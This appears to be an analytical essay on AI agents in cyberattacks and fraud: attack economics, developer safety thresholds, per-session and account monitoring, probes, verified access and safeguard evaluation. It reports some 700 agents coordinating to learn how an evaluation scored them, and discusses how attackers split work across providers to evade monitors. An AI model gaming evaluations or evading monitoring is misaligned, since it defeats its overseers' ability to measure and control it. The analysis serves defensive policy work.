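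The agents averaged nearly 60 messages and files each. A human organiser would have had to recruit and brief 700 people, and would have struggled to keep such a large group secret. The agents needed no pay, and no person had to manage them.

However, the incident doesn't show that a criminal could steer so many agents towards a goal he chose. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them, a goal nobody had given them. The number of participants also doesn't show how much each one contributed, and a much smaller group might have done as well. About 500 agents didn't join, so agents in the same evaluation don't necessarily all obey or all refuse.

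### New witnesses and the remaining jobs

An actor who replaces people with a hosted model lets the model's developer see the work. If the developer has a chance d of noticing the plan and stopping it, a plan with no human helpers has a 1 − d chance of not being stopped. In the earlier example, replacing all seven helpers would improve the actor's chances only if d were below 52%.

A developer may also see more than any one helper would, because much of the work can pass through a single account. Iranian propaganda workers hid their location from Anthropic but repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversations with Claude. Investigators at Anthropic can sometimes spot an influence operation while its organisers are still building it, before a social media company could see it. Agents also tend to leave written records, such as the 70,000 messages and files in the Hugging Face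 case, whereas two people can plan in a conversation that leaves no record.

Nobody outside these companies knows how large d is, and the companies can't count the operations they miss. Anthropic learned of some of the cases it describes only because others noticed them first. An investigative group, All Eyes on Wagner, told it about the radio operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI told it about a propaganda campaign in Kenya.

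Some jobs still need people. In the cyberattacks that Anthropic investigated, including the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, people chose the targets and reviewed the results. Someone also has to launder stolen money, often through bank accounts in real people's names. Physical work is at least as hard to hand over to agents. A group in Yemen assigned separate Claude agents to write, research and review guidance software for a rocket, but people had to build and fire the rocket, and the test seems to have failed.

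The jobs still left to people may be the ones most likely to expose the plan. Suppose six helpers write deceptive messages and each has a 2% chance of exposing a fraud, while a seventh moves the money and has a 30% chance. The fraud has a 62% chance of staying hidden. Replacing all six writers with agents raises that chance only to 70%, because the person moving the money is still involved. If all seven helpers had a 10% chance of exposing the fraud, replacing six of them would raise the chance of it staying hidden from 48% to 90%.

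Locally run models weaken the argument that developers can act as witnesses, because no developer can watch them. The Malian platform runs on the client's own machines with local models. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant from using Claude to develop the platform, but it didn't affect the copy already in use. Both open-weight models that completed most of the phone tasks ran locally and never refused.

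People running a harmful project may still have to choose between secrecy and capability. The Malian consultant used a hosted model for the engineering, which gave its developer a chance to notice him. AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at cyber tasks. If that gap holds, people could run work that now needs a hosted model on their own hardware within a year.

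Running a model locally doesn't stop other people from noticing the misuse. Banks see transfers, app companies see suspicious accounts, and victims complain. Police who seize the computer may find the agent's records on it. These risks of being caught are a serious problem for an ordinary fraudster but much less of one for a state intelligence service, since the police who would investigate the service work for the same government.

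## Does a cheaper attack mean more harm?

An agent that replaces programmers, translators or message writers makes a harmful project cheaper. Whether more harm follows depends on what was holding attackers back before. Uplift concerns a single actor, while risk is the harm to expect from everyone who might attack. For a year's attacks, that is a sum over types of actor, i:

expected harm = Σ Nᵢ × aᵢ × pᵢ × hᵢ

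Here N is the number of people or groups willing to attack, a is the number of attempts each makes in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm per success. The cost of an attempt, which Google DeepMind's framework is meant to measure, isn't in the formula, so it affects harm only by changing how many people attack, how often they try and which targets they choose.

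In the invented example below, AI cuts the cost of an attempt to a tenth for everyone.

| Type of actor | Yearly harm before | Yearly harm after |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups short of money for attempts | 100 groups × 50 attempts × 10% × $20,000 = $10 million | 100 × 500 × 10% × $20,000 = $100 million |
| Criminal groups that can collect from only five victims a year | 100 groups × 50 attempts × 10% × $20,000 = $10 million | Still $10 million |
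| Newcomers who couldn't afford to attack before | None | 1,000 people × 10 attempts × 2% × $5,000 = $1 million |

The same saving adds $90 million of harm in the first row and nothing in the second, where the groups keep more of their takings. The newcomers increase the number of attackers sixfold but add only $1 million of harm, because they rarely succeed and their victims lose less.

### Attacker scarcity

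Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that cost was the main limit. Serious intrusions have required rare experts, who can work on only a few targets at once. A software company with 50 employees faces little risk of an expert attack, even if its defences are poor, because the experts have more valuable targets. Irregular calls this attacker scarcity. It also protects large companies, since few groups can sustain an operation against a well-defended network. A model can reduce this scarcity without running a whole attack if it speeds up the steps that need an expert, because each expert can then cover more targets.

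For an attacker who wants money, a target is worth attacking if the gain from a success, V, is more than the expected cost per success, c/p. At the roughly $50 per breach estimated in the NorForge case, almost any business would be worth attacking.

Suppose the cost per successful attack falls from $10,000 to $1,000. Suppose also that 10,000 organisations are worth more than $10,000 each to an attacker, with an average value of $100,000, and another 90,000 are worth between $1,000 and $10,000, with an average of $3,000. The number of worthwhile targets rises tenfold, but their total value to attackers rises only 27%, from $1 billion to $1.27 billion. But victims can lose much more than attackers gain. If a break-in that earns $3,000 costs a small firm $50,000 to clean up, attacks on all 90,000 would do $4.5 billion of damage.

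Irregular is a security company, and it supports its argument with tests of what models can do, not with data on real victims. An October 2026 report by the security company CrowdStrike on four groups that used agents provides some evidence from real attacks. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that two of the groups had only simple scaffolds but still broke into numerous organisations. CrowdStrike concluded that the main barrier to expanding such a campaign is the token budget, not the difficulty of the engineering. *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that the least skilled group had limited knowledge of security and relied on 819 ready-made "skills" for its agent from public repositories. The group got into both government and private systems.

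Cheaper tokens should lead to more attacks if token cost is the main barrier, but tokens may already be too cheap to stop many people. In one intrusion by Vapor Panda, a group that CrowdStrike links to China, the planning agents alone used about 1.4 billion input tokens, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (2026) reports that criminals sell stolen access to AI models for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. At those prices, 1.4 billion tokens would cost between $140 and $35,000. Vapor Panda mainly used a model from DeepSeek. AISI's tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about $1.19 per 100 million tokens, and at that rate the same number of tokens would cost about $17. Token costs could therefore rule out small targets for an attacker who needs a leading model, but would hardly limit one who can use a cheap model.

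### Limits that remain when attacks are cheap

A capability can also be cheap without adding much harm. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that researchers should also ask whether attackers would adopt a capability and how much harm would follow. Attackers are more likely to adopt it if it cuts their costs, lets them reach more targets, requires little expertise and gets past defences. The harm depends on who adopts it and whether it makes a new kind of attack possible or lets more people attack.

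Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested three 2024 chat models on 100 realistic requests for help with steps in an attack. The models complied with at least 90% of the requests and answered 33% to 55% correctly. The researchers still judged the risk only moderate, because this kind of help saved attackers little money and was of little use to anyone without technical knowledge.

Phishing is Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example of a capability that had less effect than researchers expected. ChatGPT made fluent deceptive emails almost free from November 2022, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023. The nonprofit Anti-Phishing Working Group saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, which gave away domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails probably wasn't what had limited phishing,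 though they accept that attackers may have been slow to adopt AI.

They also cite a 2012 argument by Cormac Herley that scammers write implausible messages on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. For example, a convincing message might bring 1,000 replies, 20 of them from people who pay, while an implausible one might bring 50 replies, ten of them from people who pay. If each reply leads to an hour of conversation, the scammer spends 50 hours per payer with the convincing message and five with the implausible one.

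This argument depends on conversations being expensive. If an agent can hold them at almost no cost, the convincing message is the better choice because twice as many people pay. The dating scam in which Claude sent 2.36 million messages suggests that agents can already handle much of the conversation. Better writing may therefore have had little effect on fraud until AI could also handle the replies.

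Lukošiūtė and Swanda's judgement about chat models doesn't apply to 2026 agents. They noted that building agents at the time often required custom software and immense skill, and that attackers might adopt them more widely if this changed. Anyone can now download a framework for running attack agents. By the paper's criteria, agents therefore pose a greater risk than the chat models tested in it.

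Criminals also face limits after a break-in, because they still have to negotiate a ransom or find a buyer, then move the money. A group that can collect from only 20 companies a year gets no more payments from 1,000 break-ins than from 100. But it can choose the 20 richest victims, so their average loss might rise. The other 980 victims may also suffer, because stolen records and damaged systems cause harm whether or not anyone pays.

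Demand can also limit profit. If criminals steal ten times as many login details but buyers want only slightly more, the price will fall, and criminals will have less reason to steal more. Falling prices matter somewhat less for stolen access to AI models because the thief can use it himself.

The risk of being caught can also outweigh the price of an attempt, as in the earlier example, where it accounted for nearly all of the cost per success. An attacker whose government tolerates or employs him has much less reason to fear arrest, and a spy doesn't have to sell what he steals. Cheaper attacks are therefore more likely to increase espionage than crimes that depend on collecting money. These examples illustrate how the limits work, but they don't measure how strong the limits are in practice.

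### Are more attacks a different kind of risk?

IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* reports that Google considers the speed of agents' attacks newer than their methods. Attackers still get in mainly through stolen login details and unpatched systems. If agents only make these attacks more frequent, familiar defences should still work, and total harm should rise roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

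However, a large enough increase in attempts can also raise the harm per success. Irregular expects the sorting of security alerts to fail first, because it depends on how many human analysts an organisation has. Specialists who help victims recover are also limited in number. If a region's specialists can handle 20 break-ins at once and keep the loss to $100,000 each, ten break-ins cost $1 million. With 100 break-ins, 80 victims wait. If waiting raises their losses to $300,000 each, the total is $26 million, so ten times as many break-ins do 26 times as much harm.

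Speed can make an old method more dangerous too. In IT Brew's *CrowdStrike CEO*, Sam Rubin of Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks described an intrusion in which agents used 50 vulnerabilities and attack paths within ten hours. He said people would have needed a couple of weeks. A company that takes three days to respond to an alarm could have interrupted the slower attack but not the faster one.

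Data on victims and attackers could show which view is closer to the truth. If agents only add more attacks of the usual kind, the mix of victims and attackers and the losses per victim should stay much the same. If agents change the risk, small organisations should make up a growing share of the victims of long, multi-stage intrusions, more of the attackers should have little skill, and losses per victim should rise when many attacks happen at once.

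The evidence so far is mixed. The least skilled group in CrowdStrike's report is the kind of attacker the second view predicts, and another group in the report broke into at least 15 medical institutions in Argentina. But Vapor Panda's targets included foreign ministries and telephone companies, which spies have always wanted to break into.

Sudden changes in what attackers can get could also show what limits them, as the closure of Freenom seems to have done for phishing. If attacks fell after a supplier of cheap stolen AI access shut down, the cost of computing was probably a limit. If they fell after police closed a money-laundering service, attackers were probably limited by how easily they could turn their attacks into money.

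### Repair is slower than discovery

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. Google's Big Sleep agent looks for vulnerabilities and its CodeMender agent repairs them. Google says it found one flaw early enough that it may have prevented a planned mass attack. Defenders also benefit from scale, because one repair can protect every organisation that installs it.

Until users install a patch, it can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) describes a serious flaw that an AI research agent found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure, and five more did so within seven days.

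CrowdStrike (2026) looked at flaws with a published demonstration attack. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the exploitation it observed took place within 48 hours of the demonstration's release. The figure leaves out flaws that nobody was seen exploiting, so it isn't the share of all such flaws that attackers exploit within two days. Still, CyberScoop reports that Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on attackers, says the traditional 30 days for installing updates is obsolete and organisations now have 24 to 48 hours.

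A company that installs updates 30 days after release is exposed for ten days if attackers need 20 days to prepare an attack, but for 28 days if they need only two. To get back to ten days of exposure, it would have to install updates by day 12.

The number of updates makes this harder. *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (Expert Insights, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike counted 43,000 newly published flaws in part of 2026, up 62% on the year before. But attackers use very few of them. Google saw exploitation of only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, according to Help Net Security. A company that uses software with 1,000 new flaws could expect attackers to use two or three of them, but it is hard to know which. A large company can pay people to work that out and to check that each update won't break anything, while a small one may have a single technician.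 Small organisations are therefore likely to fall behind on updates even if every software maker repairs flaws quickly.

AI also adds to the work of detecting attacks. CrowdStrike found that AI agents now trigger 2.5 times as many leads for its threat hunters as manual activity does. Many of these agents are doing ordinary work, which makes malicious activity harder to pick out.

Irregular argues that attackers have an advantage because they need only one weak point among everything defenders have to protect. Better maintenance can still lower the risk. If a company has 100 systems and each has an independent 1% chance of missing an important update, there is a 63% chance that at least one is open to attack. If AI helps cut the chance for each system to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to about 10%. Irregular thinks AI can help defenders most by keeping proven protections in place, such as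 limits on what an intruder can reach from one compromised system.

Rubin says the balance has shifted towards attackers. His company sells protection, and it investigates successful attacks, so its cases leave out attacks that good maintenance prevented. The evidence on speed supports his claim more strongly for organisations that install updates slowly than for those that can update within a day or two.

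### Counting agent-run attacks and exploited flaws

CrowdStrike's counts of attacks by agents rose steeply in the autumn of 2026. In *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*, Nicole (2026) writes that Meyers reported 26 "agentic adversaries" in 30 days at the start of September. The Vanguard USA gives later counts of about 45 attacks in September and 126 in October up to the 29th.

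Google counts exploited flaws, whether or not the attackers used AI. The table shows monthly averages calculated from Google's yearly totals, as Help Net Security reports them. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before an update is available.

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Rated high risk by Google | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |

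The increase in zero-days is largely due to August, when Google counted 22. Without that month, the 2026 monthly average would be about 9.4, not far above the 2025 level. The yearly total also varies without any clear link to AI. Google counted 90 zero-days in 2025, down from an earlier record of 100, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026).

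The number of exploited flaws of all kinds rose by about two thirds, but people also published many more flaws. CrowdStrike counted 48,000 published in 2025, so the 127 that Google saw attackers exploit that year were about 0.26% of the total, close to the 0.23% for 2026. Attackers may therefore be using about the same share of a larger supply. The comparison is rough because it combines two companies' counts, and attackers have had less time to use the newest flaws. The fourfold rise in high-risk flaws is harder to explain this way because it far exceeds the growth in published flaws. None of these figures measures how many organisations were broken into, since attackers can use one flaw against a single company or thousands.

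Better detection could explain much of the rise in CrowdStrike's counts, because they include only the agent-run attacks that investigators find and recognise. The rise from 45 to 126 a month could mean that attacks became 2.8 times as common, or that attacks stayed at 225 a month while the share CrowdStrike recognised rose from 20% to 56%. The share could rise that much because investigators who have learned what one framework's traffic looks like can search for it everywhere. Luck can also help. Mynavi News reports that CrowdStrike learned the details of its four groups' operations because the attackers had left their frameworks in open directories.

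It is also unclear what CrowdStrike counts as one attack. The company told CyberScoop that Vapor Panda had compromised about 140 organisations in October, but it counted only 126 attacks for the month, so it must have grouped some victims together or left some out. Its report confirmed further activity by the intruders at only nine organisations.

Thoelcke (2026) reports in *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted* that CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, gives that share for the attacks his company tracks. The share could rise without more harm if the same attackers used AI for work they used to do by hand. It also doesn't measure how many attacks were run by agents. Thoelcke notes that CrowdStrike profits from demand for protection.

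Even investigators who handle break-ins of every kind have quickly changed their judgements about AI's role. In March 2026, Mandiant wrote that it didn't consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. Eight months later, Mandiant and Google jointly reported attackers finding and exploiting flaws without human involvement. This makes a real increase more likely, but doesn't show its size.

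Insurance claims would be a better measure of harm, because an insurer can record a victim's losses without knowing whether an agent was involved. If claims per insured company stayed flat while counts of agent-run attacks tripled, either detection had improved or agents were mostly carrying out attacks that people would otherwise have carried out themselves. If claims rose too, especially among small firms that attackers used to ignore, cheaper attacks would be the more likely explanation.

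## What should safety thresholds and safeguards do differently?

AI developers publish safety frameworks, in which they promise to add safeguards when a model becomes dangerous enough to cross a stated threshold. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, compares the cyber thresholds of six companies. Most concern models that either help people with little expertise or run attacks from start to finish without a person. A model could make attacks cheaper without crossing either kind of threshold.

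### Which thresholds would a cheaper attack cross?

Suppose a new model can't do anything that skilled attackers couldn't already do, but cuts their costs by 90%. Whether it crosses a threshold depends on how the threshold is worded. The table quotes OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and the wording that the Frontier Model Forum recorded for Anthropic and Google DeepMind in January 2026.

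| Cyber threshold | Key words | Would a 90% fall in cost cross it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Probably, if money or staff was the bottleneck |
| OpenAI, Critical | "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" or "end-to-end novel strategies" | No |
| Anthropic | "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" | Possibly, depending on what "enhance" means |
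| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Yes, if enough extra attacks follow |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | "significantly less cost and/or time" | Yes, if the losses are large enough |

To reach OpenAI's Critical level, which does not take price into account, a model must either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

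Meta's wording deals most clearly with savings in money and time. Its earlier threshold required an automated break-in to a corporate network with best-practice protection. The new one covers networks with typical security for their kind, and applies if a model could "substantially contribute" to a very damaging break-in for significantly less money or time than it would take without frontier AI. Meta has a similar threshold for mass fraud. But it doesn't put a number on "substantially" or "significantly", so two assessors could disagree about whether a 50% saving is enough.

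Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The one in the table comes closest to the formula for expected harm, because it would count extra attacks as well as more capable ones. But to apply it, the company has to estimate how many attacks will follow a fall in price, and the phishing figures show that such estimates can be badly wrong.

The frameworks also set a high bar for harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. In the earlier invented example, attacks on 90,000 small firms did $4.5 billion of damage, far below that bar. OpenAI and Meta also concentrate on harms that are immediate or can't be undone, so a steady rise in ordinary break-ins and fraud may never count. Meta says it deals with gradual harms through other processes.

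Cost does appear in one of the tests OpenAI uses to decide which dangers to track. The harm must be one that nobody could cause "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" with the tools of 2021. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise defines cyber risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Since OpenAI already considers cost when deciding which dangers to track, it could reasonably include cost in the levels too.

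### Experts, baselines and repeated price cuts

Thresholds for biology can also miss the specialist who works ten times faster with AI. OpenAI's High level for biological and chemical weapons covers "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets novices create known threats. OpenAI defines novices as people with a basic technical background in the field, which is more training than many of the novices in the trials had. Its Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole process without human intervention when connected to equipment. A model that helped a trained team produce a known weapon in a tenth of the time might reach neither level.

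Meta's thresholds cover this case better. One concerns well-resourced, highly skilled groups that obtain a known high-impact agent and scale up its production. Another concerns models that would "meaningfully accelerate" a group's work on a new agent.

In cybersecurity, the Frontier Model Forum found that frameworks generally have no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers. Microsoft is a partial exception, because its Critical level includes help for an expert actor who develops new strategies against hardened targets. The Forum suggests that highly capable attackers may gain less from AI at first, but accepts that they could do great harm. The GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 campaigns give developers reason to drop the assumption that such attackers gain less, since the groups behind them both seem to have been capable state spies, and both handed agents a large share of the work.

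Developers also use different baselines. OpenAI defines its biological High level relative to the tools available in 2021, while Amazon's cyber threshold requires material uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools. Amazon's baseline moves as public tools improve, so its threshold could miss a series of small improvements that OpenAI's fixed baseline would catch.

A threshold also stops being informative once a model has crossed it. On AISI's hardened network, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, 61% less than GPT-6 Astra's, and it finished in about a third of the time. OpenAI has no cyber level above Critical for such an improvement to reach. A price cut on an existing model may not lead to a new assessment either. Meta requires a new report for events such as major releases and significant new tools or scaffolds, but not for lower prices, although it can order a report whenever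 it chooses.

Developers could fix this by adding a limit on the expected cost per successful attack, defined for a particular actor, target and baseline. For example, a company might promise a new risk assessment when the cost of breaking into a typical mid-sized firm falls to a tenth of what a skilled criminal paid without AI, and another after each further tenfold fall. Reaching the limit should probably lead to an assessment rather than an automatic ban, because attackers may be held back by something other than money. The baseline would be the hardest part to set, since nobody seems to have published good figures for what such criminals spent before they had agents.

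### How OpenAI and Anthropic applied their thresholds

OpenAI expected longer autonomous work to raise its models' cybersecurity ratings. In December 2025, it said that models able to run for longer made brute-force attacks more feasible, and that it would plan as though each new model could reach a High cybersecurity rating, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

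On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and can trigger a security response that interrupts dangerous activity.

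OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September, the first time it had given a model that rating for cybersecurity. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed and says OpenAI had significantly strengthened its protections.

The release came 27 days after the first warning. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but the framework doesn't define that standard. The threshold led to stricter controls and some delay, but its strength depended on rules that OpenAI still had to write. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was already rewriting the whole framework in August.

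How much a model can help an attacker depends at least as much on its protections against harmful use as on its rating. On 5 November, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber the same Critical rating it had given GPT-6 Astra, but released it only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. GPT-6 Cyber is built to find and exploit security flaws, whereas the general release of GPT-6 Astra relied on protections against harmful use.

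The word "hardened" in OpenAI's definition also leaves room for disagreement. GPT-6 Astra got through AISI's hardened network every time, yet Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The Frontier Model Forum says companies agree little on what counts as best-practice security. Until they agree more, two companies could give the same model different ratings on the same evidence.

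Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers novel ones. It placed Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1 but not CB-2. As with OpenAI's two biological levels, a model could save trained scientists more and more time on known weapons without moving from CB-1 to CB-2.

### Why a single request reveals so little

Thresholds determine when a developer adds safeguards. The most familiar safeguards check one request at a time, which is much less effective with agents. A question to an answer engine may be plainly about causing harm, but an agent works through hundreds of small steps, most of which an honest user might also request. System administrators and intruders both list the machines on a network, test logins, read configuration files and copy databases. Whether those steps are harmful depends on whose network it is and what the steps add up to.

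In a hypothetical example, one session in 10,000 is malicious, and an agent takes ten steps that are each three times as common in malicious sessions as in honest ones. After one step, the chance that the session is malicious is about 0.03%. If the steps are independent evidence, that chance rises to about 2% after five steps and 86% after ten. A filter that assesses each step separately would never estimate the chance at more than about 0.03%.

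Developers can combine the evidence at several levels:

- Over a session, they can check whether the agent's steps form an attack chain.
- Over an account's history, they can look for patterns such as repeated attempts at something the model has refused. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a user who makes many queries in an hour about more and more specific attack techniques.
- Across accounts, they can look for shared payment details, tools or targets. In a campaign like the one NorForge found, each visit to an online shop might look innocent, but 1,200 unrelated shops would not.

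Checking every step with a large model would be slow and expensive. A cheaper option is a linear probe, a small classifier that monitors the internal activity of the agent's model. It adds little delay, but developers usually have to retrain it for each new model, and it may miss complicated cases. A developer could run probes on everything, send suspicious sessions to a larger model, and have people review the few that remain.

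Methods that wait for more evidence can act too late. The ShinyHunters affiliates took over a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so a review of the account the next day would have come too late to stop them. In the ten-step example, the system would have to act after five steps, when 98% of the sessions it stopped would belong to honest users. A graduated response would work better, with the developer asking for proof of authorisation after five steps and suspending the account only after ten.

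### False alarms, privacy and lost defensive work

Attackers are rare among users, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of a developer's million accounts are malicious, and its detector catches 90 of them.

| Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Attackers caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Review time at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 3,363 hours |
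| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 363 hours |

Combining evidence over a longer period should reduce false alarms, but it also reduces users' privacy. To judge an account by a month of activity, a developer has to keep that month's records and let software, and sometimes people, read them. Linking accounts means comparing users who have no connection with one another. The Frontier Model Forum says it is hard to define abusive patterns without invading privacy or flagging legitimate research.

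Attackers can also spread their work across companies so that no single company sees the whole campaign. Developers could share what they know, as OpenAI did when it told Anthropic about the propaganda campaign in Kenya. The Forum supports this kind of exchange but notes that legal limits, privacy and commercial secrecy hinder it. Sharing technical signs of an attack, such as a server's address, would reveal less about honest users than sharing their conversations.

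Security professionals trigger many of the false alarms because their work resembles an attack. A tester hired to break into a company's network will follow much the same attack chain as a criminal, so more evidence about the steps won't tell them apart. In RAND's trial, half the participants with AI had a request refused, though the exercise was authorised. If filters stop a tester from finding a flaw, a criminal using another model may find it first.

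### Verified access for security professionals

Developers can separate testers from attackers by checking who the user is. OpenAI does this through its Daybreak programme, and Anthropic through its Cyber Verification Program. Daybreak Red is OpenAI's tier for advanced, authorised work such as testing a client's defences and developing exploits. CNA reports that only selected Daybreak Red customers had GPT-6 Cyber at first, and the rest were to get access over several weeks. OpenAI gave every Daybreak Red customer its older GPT-5.6 Cyber, which it had rated High.

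OpenAI reports that its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. The model also helped produce working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI has disclosed 304 critical Linux findings to the software's maintainers, along with proposed fixes.

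These figures are good evidence that powerful cyber models can help defenders, but they come from OpenAI itself. The Firefox figure, at least, describes what OpenAI's researchers found, not what verified customers did. The figures don't show how many honest applicants OpenAI rejected, how long approval took, or whether anyone misused the access. They also count flaws found, and although Mozilla has begun releasing fixes, a flaw remains useful to attackers until people install the fix. A better measure of the programme would be the share of reported flaws whose fixes users had installed within, say, 30 days.

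The Frontier Model Forum points out that identity checks can fail because people fake credentials, change employers or misuse a genuine position, and that manual checks are hard to do on a large scale. If a developer verifies 5,000 people and one in 1,000 misuses the access or loses control of an account each year, there will be five dangerous accounts a year. Developers therefore still need to monitor verified users, but reviewers could check their activity against the targets they have permission to test.

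Strict checks also favour large organisations. A small charity or a lone maintainer of open-source software may not have the paperwork or staff to qualify. If only wealthy companies get the best tools, small organisations will be the last to benefit, even though cheap attacks now threaten them too. Developers could reduce this problem by letting verified specialists use the tools on behalf of many small clients.

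### Valuing a safeguard by the delay it causes

No combination of filters, monitoring and identity checks will stop every attacker. A more useful question is how much time and money the safeguards make attackers spend, and how many attackers give up as a result. The AI Security Institute (AISI), with Redwood Research, the MATS training programme and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has proposed a way to estimate this. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes it as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

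The method works as follows:

1. Testers try to get past the safeguards and record the effort it takes. Testing all the safeguards together is often impractical, so they can test each part and combine the results.
2. The developer puts this effort into an uplift model, along with tests of what the AI can do and estimates of who might misuse it. The uplift model estimates how many people the extra work would deter, and how much risk remains.
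3. The developer compares the remaining risk with a limit it set in advance.
4. After release, it keeps testing, for example by paying people who report ways past the safeguards. If the estimated risk rises above the limit, it strengthens the safeguards or changes how people can use the model.

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Situation | People who attempt the crime each year | Chance that each succeeds | Successes a year |
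|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Model without safeguards | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| Safeguards that take a month to get past | 120 | 2% | 2.4 |
| The same safeguards after someone shares a way past that takes a day | 290 | 5% | 14.5 |

If the developer's limit is three additional successes a year, the safeguards are good enough in the third row, where the model adds 1.4, but not in the fourth, where it adds 13.5. The model is the same in both rows, so testing has to continue after release.

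The same delay can matter much less to an attacker who uses agents on many targets. Each of the NorForge hacker's roughly 100 breaches cost an estimated $50. If such an attacker has to spend $5,000 once to get past a safeguard, that adds $50 per breach, for a total of $100. If the developer finds and bans him after every ten breaches, and he has to spend the $5,000 again each time, that adds $500 per breach. Account monitoring is therefore worth more against large campaigns than a filter that an attacker has to defeat only once, even if the filter is harder to defeat.

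Combining results from separate tests can make safeguards look better than they are. Suppose a filter and an account monitor each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% do. The Frontier Model Forum says that tests of the whole system can reveal weaknesses that tests of its parts miss. Developers who can't test the whole system in every case could at least test it in a sample of cases, to measure how often the safeguards miss the same attacks.

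The uplift model's weakest inputs are probably those about how people behave. Testers can measure how many hours they need to get past a safeguard, but not how many criminals would give up after the same number of hours. Banned accounts could provide better data. If 1,000 users meet a new restriction and 700 stop trying, while 200 succeed after a week, the developer has a rough estimate of deterrence and delay. Some of the 700 will have moved to another model, though, so the developer should not count all of them as deterred.

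### Do open-weight models make this pointless?

A developer can't monitor or ban someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, and further training can remove the model's learned refusals. An attacker can therefore avoid all these measures by accepting a somewhat weaker model. AISI put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at cyber tasks. If that lag held, open-weight models would match GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities between January and April 2027.

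The objection is right that safeguards on closed models can't prevent misuse permanently, but that isn't a strong reason to drop them. AISI warned that open-weight developers might not repeat the latest jump in ability, in which case their lag behind closed models would grow. Running a large model privately also takes equipment and some skill, which a novice may lack. And because the lag applies to everyone, the most capable attack tools at any time are those that developers can still restrict.

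Open-weight releases can weaken the rules for closed models. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first make sure that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This resembles the marginal risk argument that a restriction achieves little if the same help is freely available elsewhere. But if each company relaxes its rules in response to the others, all of them could end up with weak safeguards, even if no single decision adds much risk.

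The best reply to the objection is that a delay gives other people time to prepare. In cybersecurity, defenders with early access can repair flaws before attackers have an equally good model for finding them. How much the delay helps depends on how quickly defenders make repairs, as this invented example shows.

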